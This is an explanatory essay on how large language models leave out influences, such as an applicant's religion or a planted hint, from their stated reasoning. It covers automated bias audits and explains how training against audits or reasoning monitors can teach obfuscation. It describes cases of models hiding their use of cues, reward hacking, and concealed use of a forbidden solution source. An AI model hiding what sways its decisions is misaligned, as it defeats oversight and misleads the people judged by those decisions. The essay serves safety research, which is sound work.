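# Could Training Models to Pass Audits Teach Them to Hide What Influences Them?

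## Influences, stated reasons and the three possible outcomes of training

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give reasons for their answers, but those reasons often omit something that changed the answer. Researchers can now find many of these omissions with automated tests, and a developer who learns of one may want to train the model until it passes the test. This training may remove the omitted factor's influence, lead the model to state that influence openly, or leave the influence in place and make it harder to find.

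Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one version and approved the other, and neither explanation mentioned religion. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but wrote in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

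One such pair could be due to chance, but an automated audit found that across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. An audit here is a test of whether something in the input changes a model's answer and whether the model's response discloses that influence. It usually involves changing the input and comparing the answers.

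Religion is an *influence* on these decisions, meaning a feature of the input that systematically changes the answer, whether or not it should. The applicant's income is also an influence, and a proper one. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" in the same descriptive sense and leave it to others to judge which biases are unfair. The narrower term *cue* means a piece of text, such as "I think it's B", that an experimenter or user adds to a prompt and that points toward one answer without giving valid evidence for it.

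### Reasoning that a model writes down

A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimeters, a model might first work out that the third side is 13 and then add the three sides to get 30. Writing the steps down often helps the model reach the right answer. It also gives people a chance to check how the model got there.

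*Verbalization* means that, in this reasoning, the model names an influence as a factor in its answer. Repeating the sentence about religion while summarizing the application would not count.

Models now develop much of this reasoning through reinforcement learning. In each of many rounds, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. On a math problem, the reward may depend only on whether the final answer is right. Training still shapes the ungraded reasoning, because whatever reasoning tends to come before right answers becomes more common along with them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the process as a search for the chains of thought most useful for getting a high-reward answer. This gives us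 good reason to expect a chain of thought to contain useful working, but much less reason to expect it to list every influence, since a factor can change the answer without the model needing to write it down.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues documented the gap between what influences a model's answers and the reasons it states, in models that are now old. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Turpin co-wrote, describes the tests. In one, the model saw a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A), then a new question. In another, the user suggested an answer. The models shifted toward the option that the cue favored and wrote reasoning to support it, without mentioning the pattern or the suggestion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not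 Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's two models were GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and that their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

The reasoning in such cases can look sensible. In an example from Chua and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote that oil spills typically reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. When the prompt included a cue toward option B, it wrote that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on balance. A reader who saw only one of these passages would have little to object to, and would have to compare the two to notice the cue's influence. The same researchers read 1,040 answers that had gone along with a cue, and for most kinds of cue they found no mention of it. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, GPT-3.5 mentioned it 4% of the time.

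Models trained to reason at length might do better, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two of them. It added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One kind cited an expert's opinion, and another cited an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. The other four gave the answer through a visual pattern, data attached to the question, grading code, or a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

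*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) later reused the design and explains its logic. The experimenter asks the model each question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced the answer. The experimenter then measures, for those cases only, how often the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought.

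Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model, in 39%. For the unauthorized-access hint, VentureBeat's *Don't believe reasoning models' chains of thought, says Anthropic* gives 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also studied what happened when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, a form of *reward hacking* (collecting reward by a route the designers did not intend). Young reports that the model mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

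The exact percentages deserve some caution. Young retested DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' tests. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the language model judging the responses took a broader view of what counts as acknowledgment. Across twelve openly released models, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It also depended heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the unauthorized-access hint 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a hint claiming they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. Two ways of scoring the same models' responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The results still show that models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer, but how often depends on the model, the hint and the judge.

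Models may be more likely to leave an influence unmentioned when they can use it without written reasoning. The evaluation organization METR repeated a similar test that Anthropic had run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result within error. But METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that the hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything. METR therefore built harder clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. Among 21,272 responses to these, it found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the reasoning nor mentioned the clue. This is reassuring about elaborate hidden plans but less so about loans, because a model needs no written reasoning to use a sentence about an applicant's religion.

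### Faithfulness and monitorability

*Faithfulness* is how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A faithful explanation need not record every internal step, but Barez and colleagues ask that it identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combine. In one failure they cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits as taught in school.

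Chua and colleagues use a more practical standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it lets a reader predict what the model will do with other inputs. The loan explanations fail this test because someone who read that the debt-to-income ratio was insurmountable would wrongly expect the model to reject the same application again with a different sentence about religion.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that leaves out a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text must compress what a model computes. They also found that allowing more computation at answer time raised mention of hints to as much as 90% in some settings. Their objection counts against the claim that the whole chain of thought is a fabrication. It does not help the lender much, because if religion influenced the decision and the explanation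 left it out, the lender still does not know about it.

*Monitorability*, a different property, is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can predict or detect a given aspect of the model's behavior. The reader is often a second model, called a *monitor*, which flags whatever its operators told it to look for. OpenAI notes that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as on the model it monitors.

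A model's reasoning can leave out a clue's influence and still reveal that the model used the clue. METR had OpenAI's model o3 read chains of thought without seeing the clues and judge whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases, and did about as well on the simplest clues, which models often failed to acknowledge. The math problems were too hard for the models to solve without a clue, so a correct answer after poor working was presumably suspicious. A loan decision lacks this kind of evidence, since approvals and denials both read like ordinary credit judgments.

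The opposite failure also occurs, when monitors have a model's reasoning but still misjudge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three models another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code, along with the code, the final answers and reference answers. The jury graded 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by always giving the most common grade.

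Li and colleagues also warn against treating the raw chain of thought, a provider's summary of it and the explanation shown to a user as the same thing. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found words referring to the hint in the reasoning but not in the final answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%. A user who sees only the final answer would miss most of what the model had written about the hint.

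### Removal, added verbalization and obfuscation

An audit doesn't change a model, but training on the audit's result changes the model's parameters. A developer could reward the loan model for giving both versions of an application the same decision, for mentioning religion whenever it affected the decision, or for producing reasoning that a monitor does not flag. In each case, the developer rewards a score that is only a proxy for what they want.

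This is why *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) advises against training on its own measure. It cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more open to the idea, arguing that training on imperfect measures of good behavior can help produce good behavior. But it grants that such training also partly optimizes for misbehavior that the measure misses, and that measures are much more useful for evaluation if developers keep them out of training.

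Two questions sort the possible results. Does the influence still change the answer, and does the model name it?

| | The model names the influence | The model does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| **The influence changes the answer** | Added verbalization, if training brought the model here | The loan model as the audit found it; also *obfuscation*, if training has erased the signs that gave the influence away |
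| **The influence does not change the answer** | A false admission: the model cites something that made no difference | *Removal*, provided the same holds on inputs unlike those in training |

How often a model follows a cue and how often it fails to mention having done so are separate questions. *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) measured both in eleven models given simple cues. Gemini 3 Flash followed the cues most often but was in the middle of the group for failing to mention it. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of failing to mention it, though it followed cues only moderately often.

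Training will rarely produce just one of the three outcomes. Suppose a cue changes a model's answers to 40 questions out of 100, and the model names the cue in 10 of those 40. Full removal of the influence would reduce the changed answers to zero. Added verbalization would leave them at 40 and raise the mentions from 10 toward 40, while the simplest form of obfuscation would leave them at 40 and reduce the mentions to zero. Now suppose that training cuts the changed answers to 20 and the mentions to 1. The cue influences the model less than before, but the remaining cases are harder to spot because the model names the cue in only 5% of them, down from 25%. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports a mixture of this kind after consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same with and without a cue.

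Obfuscation can also happen without any change in what the model mentions. The influence might disappear on the inputs used in the audit but persist on others, such as applications that reveal the applicant's religion only through the name of a charity. Anyone who filled in the table using only the audit's cases would then mistakenly record a removal.

A model can learn to obfuscate without intending to hide anything. For example, the loan model might write two responses to the same application, letting religion tip the decision in both but mentioning it in only one. If a monitor flags that response and the flag lowers its reward, training makes responses like the other one more likely. After enough repetitions, the model stops mentioning religion but still lets it tip decisions. Moth populations on sooty trees grew darker in a similar way, because birds picked off the pale moths.

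A model also doesn't need to do any extra work to leave an influence out of its stated reasons. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* observes that a model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which consideration to raise next and which answer to favor, and that an unmentioned piece of information can tilt these choices while the text stays plausible. The debt-to-income ratio that was treated as fatal in one application and tolerable in the other fits this description well. A model could also conceal an influence deliberately, but Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the damage to oversight would be the same, because someone who relies on the stated reasons misses the influence in either case.

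## How an automated audit finds an influence the model does not mention

The audit in the loan example found the influence of religion without anyone having to suspect it first. Arcuschin and colleagues built a pipeline in which one language model proposes features of an application that might matter, others write test cases and read the target model's explanations, and a statistical test identifies the features that changed the target model's decisions. The pipeline needs only the target model's inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor could run it on a model whose parameters are secret.

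They call what they are looking for an *unverbalized bias*, and they define it in two parts. Take a concept, such as belonging to a minority religion, and write two versions of each application, one that promotes the concept and one that removes or reverses it. Most pairs will get the same decision twice. The concept is an unverbalized bias if:

1. among the pairs whose decision flips, significantly more flip in one direction than in the other, and
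2. the model cites the concept as a reason in at most 30% of those flipped pairs.

The audit counts a concept as mentioned if either explanation in a pair cites it, paraphrases it, or dismisses it as "not a factor".

### Proposing concepts and writing the pairs

A lender would probably think to check for gender and race, but might not think to check whether the model favors formal prose. To get a wider list, the pipeline sorts the applications into ten groups with similar text and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and lists attributes that a biased person might act on without admitting it. o3 doesn't see the target model's decisions, so its list is a guess based only on the applications.

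For each concept, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it to an application, another for removing it, and a short guide to recognizing it in an explanation. A cheaper model then uses the instructions to produce the two versions. For gender in résumés, it might change "He/him" to "She/her", or "Neil" to "Neila", and leave the rest unchanged.

Some concepts are hard to change in isolation. The pipeline added responsibilities and achievements when it lengthened a résumé and cut them when it shortened one, so a preference for the longer version could be a reasonable preference for a better-documented candidate. Another model therefore rates how well up to 100 pairs isolate each concept, and the pipeline keeps the concept only if at least three quarters of those pairs isolate it well. This check removed 235 of 556 concepts, or 42%.

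### Setting aside what the model mentions

The pipeline filters out openly cited concepts twice. The first time, before any testing, it collects the target model's responses to the unedited applications and drops every concept the model cites in more than 30% of those responses. This saves money on tests, since a concept the model routinely gives as a reason is unlikely to be a hidden influence.

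The second filter applies the same 30% threshold during testing, but only to pairs in which the decision flipped. If both decisions were the same, the pair gives no evidence that the concept mattered, so an explanation that omits it may be accurate. Including these pairs would overstate how often the model omits a real influence.

GPT-5-mini reads the explanations and judges whether they cite the concept. It agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 84 of 100 test responses. When it disagreed, it more often found a citation where the humans found none, so the filter is more likely to discard a hidden influence than to report a stated one as hidden.

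### Testing whether the decisions shift

Suppose a model reviews 2,500 pairs of loan applications, and the two applications in each pair differ only in the applicant's religion. In 224 pairs the model approves the minority-religion version and rejects the other, and in 131 pairs it does the reverse. These counts are illustrative, chosen to match the published gap of 3.7 percentage points: (224 − 131) / 2,500 ≈ 0.037.

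Some of these flips would probably happen even if religion had no influence. The target models ran with some randomness in their answers and responded to each version once, so a borderline applicant could be approved one time and rejected the next. Chance should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other, however. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, measures how far the flips depart from an even split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the statistic as

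(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. The 2,145 pairs without a flip do not enter the formula. Here the statistic is 93² / 355, or about 24.4. If religion made no difference, it would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 24.4 would turn up less than once in a million tries.

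The 5% standard is too lax for an audit that tests many concepts at once. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the loan task, 84 concepts passed the first filter, and testing each at 5% would produce about four false alarms even if none had any influence. The pipeline therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of concepts tested. With 84 concepts, each needs a p-value (the probability of a split this uneven by chance) below about 0.0006. The statistic must then reach about 11.8, which the religion example easily exceeds.

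Running every concept on every application would be expensive, so the pipeline starts with 200 applications and adds more in stages. Checking the results after each stage raises the risk of a false alarm, so the pipeline uses a rule from clinical trials, O'Brien-Fleming spending, that requires much stronger evidence early on. With half the applications used, the p-value in this example would have to be around one in a million. The pipeline also stops testing a concept when simulations put its chance of reaching significance below 1%. Together these rules cut the cost by about a third. The whole study cost roughly $5,000, or $97 for each bias it found, which is cheap enough for a developer to repeat the audit on successive versions of a model.

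For Claude Sonnet 4 on loans, the steps narrowed the list as follows.

| Step | Concepts removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| o3 proposes concepts | | 256 |
| Remove duplicates | 65 | 191 |
| Remove concepts whose pairs differ in other ways | 39 | 152 |
| Remove concepts cited in over 30% of ordinary responses | 68 | 84 |
| Remove concepts cited in over 30% of flipped pairs | 59 | 25 |
| Remove concepts without a significant effect | 22 | 3 |

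The three that remained concerned race, ethnicity and religion.

### What the audit found

Arcuschin and colleagues audited seven models on three tasks: choosing candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students to a selective university. The pipeline reported 52 unverbalized biases, with different tests of the same attribute counted separately. The effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0.

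In hiring, typical effects were 3 to 5 points. Five of the seven models favored female candidates, and five favored candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. In an earlier manual audit of the same résumés, Karvonen and Marks found effects of 6 to 12 points and showed that written reasoning reduces them. The pipeline also found preferences that the manual audit had not covered. QwQ-32B, an open Chinese model, favored candidates who spoke Spanish for a job that did not require it, and both of Google's Gemma models favored loan applications written in a formal tone.

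The largest loan effect came from Claude Sonnet 4, which approved applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority 6.0 percentage points more often. One pair of applications described a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. The model found this income suspiciously high for the job and raised the possibility of fraud when the janitor was described as Caucasian, but called it a strong income when the janitor was described as African American. Across the ethnicity pairs where its decision flipped, the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7%.

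All the gender effects favored women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favored the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that earlier training against discrimination may have overcorrected, though they have no direct evidence for this.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics unusually often. For one race-related concept in admissions, it cited race in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It described one applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and counted this in her favor. The pipeline reported no unverbalized biases for Grok in admissions, but its first filter had removed 69 of the 79 concepts before they were tested for an effect on Grok's decisions. Race could therefore have influenced Grok as much as it influenced any other model.

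All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may show smaller effects. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2, which makes a 3-point preference like those found earlier unlikely. But names were the only cue, and most models ran without written reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about whether newer models respond to religion or writing style, or whether they would mention it if they did.

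### Influences the audit can miss

To test the pipeline on known cases, Arcuschin and colleagues used instructions to plant biases in Gemma 3 27B. They covered 20 concepts in both directions, and told the model to hide each bias in one case and state it in another, for 80 cases in total. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%) and correctly filtered out all 40 overt ones. It missed six secret biases because the judge mistook related words in ordinary financial reasoning for an admission.

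That is a good result for the later steps of the pipeline, but it probably overstates how many natural biases the audit would catch. The secret instructions told the model always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other, a far stronger bias than a 3-point preference. The 20 concepts also came from the pipeline's earlier list, so the test could not reveal an influence that o3 had failed to propose.

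An influence that nobody proposes goes untested. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a pipeline called CHIVE, which samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, flags unexpected behavior and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. Few people would have listed parameter names as a possible bias in advance. But CHIVE needs a response that looks odd, and an ordinary loan approval does not, so it will tend to miss different influences than a method that tests proposed ones.

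Some concepts fail because the pipeline cannot vary them without changing something else. One attempt to test age in hiring added jobs going back twenty years to one résumé and compressed the other into three years, which also changed the candidate's experience. A model could still discriminate by age, but the quality check rightly rejected this version of the test before it could measure that.

The pipeline can also miss small effects. With typical sample sizes and the Bonferroni correction, it has an 80% chance of finding an effect of about 4 to 5 points, which is larger than the average effect it reported. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan audit on Gemma 3 12B five times with different random seeds, it found a gender bias every time but a preference for minority ethnicity only twice. A single run that finds no influence is therefore poor evidence that a small one is absent.

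The sizes of the effects that the audit reports are also uncertain. Only 35 of the 52 effects (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, even though all 52 passed a stricter significance test. This is probably because the intervals come from a formula (Agresti-Caffo) designed for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing. For religion, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points. An interval that used the pairing would run from roughly 2 to 5 points on the illustrative counts above.

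McNemar's test compares how many decisions change in each direction, so it can also miss an influence that helps some applicants and hurts others. If religion changed 178 decisions one way and 177 the other, the statistic would be almost zero. Applicants of each religion would do about equally well on average, even though religion had changed 355 decisions.

A model might justify a decision by citing a proxy, such as an activity associated with a religion, without naming the religion. The definition counts implicit references as mentions, but Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their judge does not catch this kind. The audit would then report religion as unmentioned even though the explanation hinted at it. A person reading the explanation could also mistake the activity for an innocent reason.

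*Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that models could recover applicants' sociocultural background from proxies left in de-identified résumés. An audit that edits one name, or one sentence about religion, measures only the effect of that edit, so it can miss the effect of what the model might infer from the rest of the application.

The format of the test can also change the result. In the same study, seven of nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of side-by-side comparisons when ties were allowed. When they had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the candidate listed first, and the results looked like severe discrimination against minority candidates. This apparent discrimination disappeared when ties were allowed again.

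Vohra and Ravikiran found that models also tend to recognize side-by-side comparisons of otherwise identical applications as tests, calling them fairness or bias tests 89% of the time when asked openly what the request was for. They always rated the candidates equally, even when the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference. Arcuschin and colleagues' audit shows the target model one application at a time, which removes this particular sign that it is being tested.

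### How mentions alone can change the verdict

Another problem is that, under the second half of the definition, the audit can stop reporting a bias even though the model's decisions haven't changed. Suppose the model cites religion in 44 of the 355 illustrative flips. That is 12.4%, the published rate, so the audit reports an unverbalized bias. If a later version of the model makes exactly the same decisions but cites religion in 107 of the flips, the rate is 30.1%, just over the threshold, and the pipeline drops the concept.

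The gap is still 3.7 points and the test statistic still 24.4. In the other 248 flips, the model still gives reasons that don't include religion. An auditor who saw only the list of reported biases could not tell this model from one that had stopped responding to religion, and a developer who trained on that list would reward either change.

The 63 extra mentions would count even if they denied that the concept affected the decision. Grok sometimes noted an applicant's demographics in loan decisions and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues list this among the filter's weaknesses, because such a remark can remove a concept that the model never gave as a reason. If a model wrote "religion is not a factor" in every response, religion could change its decisions without ever appearing in the results.

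The threshold can also flag a model that mentions religion every time it changes the decision. If chance accounted for 131 flips in each direction, religion would explain only the remaining 93. A model that cited religion in exactly those 93 would have a mention rate of 26%, and the audit would still report the bias as unverbalized. The actual rate of 12.4% is low even compared with 26%, since 44 mentions could cover at most about half of the 93 flips.

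The exact threshold made little difference in the published results, because the models mentioned most concepts either very often or hardly ever. Moving the first filter's threshold to 20% or 40% would have changed the outcome for only about 5 or 6% of concepts. But Arcuschin and colleagues audited finished models and did not train any on the audit's results, so their findings cannot show whether mention rates would stay so clearly separated if a model were rewarded for passing.

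They did show that instructions alone can stop a model from mentioning something that still influences its answers. They told GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, to answer as a radical Republican and asked whether it agreed with political statements. The assigned identity raised its rate of agreement by 32 points, and the model's reasoning mentioned the identity 48% of the time. When they also told it to keep the identity out of its reasoning, mentions fell to zero and the effect on its answers was 39 points.

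## What a model is rewarded for when an audit score becomes a training signal

Suppose an audit shows the developer of the loan model that religion changes some of the model's decisions, and the developer then uses the audit score as the reward in training. Training adjusts the model based only on the score each attempt receives. If a model that ignores religion and a model that hides its use of religion would get the same score, the developer has no reason, from the score alone, to expect one rather than the other.

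Training could remove the influence, get the model to admit it, or leave it hidden. It could also produce a model that writes "religion may have affected this decision" in every response, whether or not that is true. The table shows how these four kinds of model would score under five signals a developer might use.

| | Penalty for mentioning religion | Copying the response given without the religious detail | Matching only the approval rate | Reward for reasoning that lets a reader predict religion's effect | Penalty for unmentioned influence |
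|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not influenced** | Full score | Full score | Full score | Full score | Full score |
| **Influenced and says so** | Loses | Loses most, for both the answer and the admission | Loses | Full score | Full score |
| **Influenced and silent** | Full score | Loses, for the answer | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| **Stock disclaimer** | Loses | Loses, at least for the disclaimer | Depends only on its decisions | Loses where religion had no effect | Full score |
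| **What the signal cannot separate** | No influence and hidden influence | Nothing in principle, but silence scores above admission | Admission and silence | No influence and admitted influence | Everything except silent influence |

### Where the scores come from

Of the five signals, only a penalty for mentioning religion rewards a model as much for hiding religion's influence as for not being influenced by it. Admitting the influence earns less than either. The loan model would also have to change less to get a full score by hiding the influence than by removing it. It already leaves religion out of 311 of the 355 illustrative flips, so it would only have to stop mentioning it in the other 44.

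To train by copying, the developer takes the model's response to an application without the religious detail and trains the model to give the same response when the detail is present. Training raises the probability of that target response, which splits into two parts:

log P(response) = log P(reasoning) + log P(answer | reasoning)

A model that copied the target perfectly would no longer be influenced by religion. But the reasoning may be hundreds of words long and the answer only one. Since the target never mentions religion, a model can match it somewhat better just by becoming less likely to mention religion. The model is trained on the answer only as a continuation of the target's reasoning, which already supports the target's decision. Training doesn't directly score what the model would decide after its own reasoning, if religion had biased that reasoning.

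Matching the approval rate does not directly target the model's wording, because it compares only how often the model approves with and without the detail. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* warns that this works only if the model's mentions of the detail can vary independently of its decisions. If the model mentions religion almost only in attempts where religion swayed the decision, penalizing those attempts also penalizes the mentions.

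Both signals also fail to distinguish helpful influences from harmful ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared four consistency-training methods on two small models that answered without written reasoning. Each method reduced a cue's effect on the answers, whether the cue was right or wrong. A lender would want an applicant's religion to have less effect on the model's answers, but a user who correctly points out a mistake would want the model to change its answer.

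Rewarding a model for predictable reasoning does not discourage it from being influenced by a cue. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) have a second model read the reasoning and predict what the answer would be without the cue. They point out that a model trained this way may still defer to a supposed Stanford professor, as long as it says so.

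How poorly a model scores under this signal for never admitting influence depends on how often the cue works. Hase and Potts's training cues changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 35% of the time. If the reader simply believed the reasoning, a model that never admitted influence would lead it to the right prediction in the other 65% of cases, while a model that always admitted influence would do so in only 35%. With their test cues, which worked 16% of the time, never admitting influence would produce the right prediction in 84% of cases. Plain accuracy would therefore favor never admitting influence over always admitting it, and by more as the influence became rarer. Hase and Potts instead judge the trained models by the geometric mean of how often the reader detects influence when it is present and how often it finds none when it is absent, which is zero for a model that always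 or never admits influence.

The last column is closest to the audit's own definition of an unverbalized bias. A stock disclaimer is the easiest way to satisfy it, because the model doesn't have to change its decisions or work out which ones religion affected.

*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in a model that was not rewarded for disclaimers. The researchers first taught the model to name cues that swayed it, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following cues. They tracked balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model named a cue that had mattered and how often it did not mention one that had not. This rose from 68% to 77% and then fell to 57%, as the model came to name the cue almost every time. By the end the cue determined every answer, so naming it every time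 was technically the best policy, and no test on those questions could have distinguished an honest model from one repeating a stock phrase. To tell the two apart, a developer needs cases in which the cue is present but doesn't change the answer.

### How an influence that escapes the monitor can spread

The table shows which models score equally well, but not which of them training will produce. For example, a model might make 100 attempts at a task, 40 of them swayed by an influence that the developer wants to remove. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and catches 38 of the 40 (95%), and the developer leaves those 38 out of training. The remaining training data contains 60 clean attempts and the two influenced ones that the monitor missed.

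Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a GPT-4o monitor caught 95% of instances of two widespread coding hacks when it read an OpenAI model's reasoning along with its actions. It caught 60% when it read only the actions.

Now suppose the hidden influence helps with the task, so each of those two attempts earns twice the reward of a clean one. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the ratio of attempts with hidden influence to clean attempts doubles every round.

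| Round | Hidden influence : clean | Share with hidden influence |
|---|---|---|
| After the monitor's first pass | 2 : 60 | 3% |
| 1 | 4 : 60 | 6% |
| 2 | 8 : 60 | 12% |
| 3 | 16 : 60 | 21% |
| 4 | 32 : 60 | 35% |
| 5 | 64 : 60 | 52% |

After five rounds, more than half of the attempts are influenced, up from 40% at the start, and the monitor flags none of them. Raising the monitor's catch rate from 95% to 99% would only delay the crossover until the eighth round.

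The example depends most on the assumption that whatever escapes the monitor once will escape it again. This is reasonable if the two attempts that escaped share a habit, such as never writing about the influence. If they escaped by luck, the monitor would catch 95% of their successors too. The odds would then double but also shrink twentyfold each round, a net tenfold fall, and the influence would nearly disappear. Real monitors probably miss attempts for both reasons, and training favors whichever differences between missed and caught attempts the model can repeat.

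The other, cruder assumptions are that the monitor never flags a clean attempt, clean attempts never get better at the task, and no new kinds of attempt appear. Real algorithms also nudge the model's parameters toward attempts that scored above average instead of multiplying attempts in strict proportion to reward, so the number of rounds here is not a forecast. But an actual run can involve a great many small updates, which gives even a small advantage time to add up. If hidden influence earned only 10% more reward than clean work, it would pass the halfway mark in the 36th round.

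If developers used the monitor only to reject answers after training, two bad attempts would still get through for every 60 good ones, but that ratio would stay fixed. Baker and colleagues draw the same contrast between filtering and training. They say the bad behavior left after filtering is necessarily what the monitor misses, while reinforcement learning can make its share grow or shrink, depending on which behavior is easier to learn and earns more reward.

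### Whether the influence helps the model earn its reward

The share of hidden influence would have stayed at 3% if it had earned the same reward as clean work, and would have fallen to almost zero if it had earned half as much. The effect of an audit signal therefore depends heavily on what else the developer rewards.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. A reward model, a separate model trained to score responses, gave higher scores to correct answers but lowered the scores of those that admitted using the book. The highest-scoring response was one that used the book without admitting it.

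Other demands on the reasoning don't cause this conflict. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that rewarding legible reasoning may be roughly independent of most rewards for answers, whereas penalizing talk of reward hacking conflicts with them. A model can write clearly about a shortcut and still take it, so rewarding clarity gives it no reason to hide the shortcut. The audit signal and the task reward can also favor the same behavior. When a cue points to a wrong option and the task reward depends on the right one, a model that learns to ignore the cue does better on both.

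Turpin and colleagues use similar reasoning to compare training a model to admit a cue's influence with training it to resist that influence, in each case before reinforcement learning that rewards following cues. A model can admit the influence and still earn the reward, but resisting the influence works directly against earning it. Consistency training, which teaches resistance, had cut the influence of cues not used in that training from 10% to 2.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to over 99%, and the model named the cue in only 1% of cases. This is an extreme test, since nine tenths of the training questions rewarded the cued wrong answer, but it shows that a developer cannot count on an influence staying low if later training rewards it.

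A social bias can raise a model's reward, depending on what the lender rewards. If the reward is based on repayment, and religion doesn't help predict repayment beyond what the rest of the application shows, then using religion doesn't increase the reward. If the reward is based on agreement with past loan officers who favored applicants of certain religions, or on scores from a reward model with the same preference, then using religion does increase it. When users rate the answers, following a user's stated opinion will often increase the reward too, because people tend to like being agreed with. Before any training, a developer can get a rough idea of whether an influence is rewarded by taking the pairs in which the decision flipped and checking which version earned more task reward.

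A bias can survive even if it earns no extra reward, because a penalty for mentioning it gives the model no reason to drop it. The problem is worse with the loan model, because a monitor that looks for mentions of religion would catch about 12% of the influenced decisions instead of 95%. In the example above, it would remove 5 of the 40 influenced attempts, leaving 35 alongside 60 clean ones. Attempts with hidden influence would then make up 37% of the total even without extra reward. If they earned double the reward, they would outnumber the clean ones after one round.

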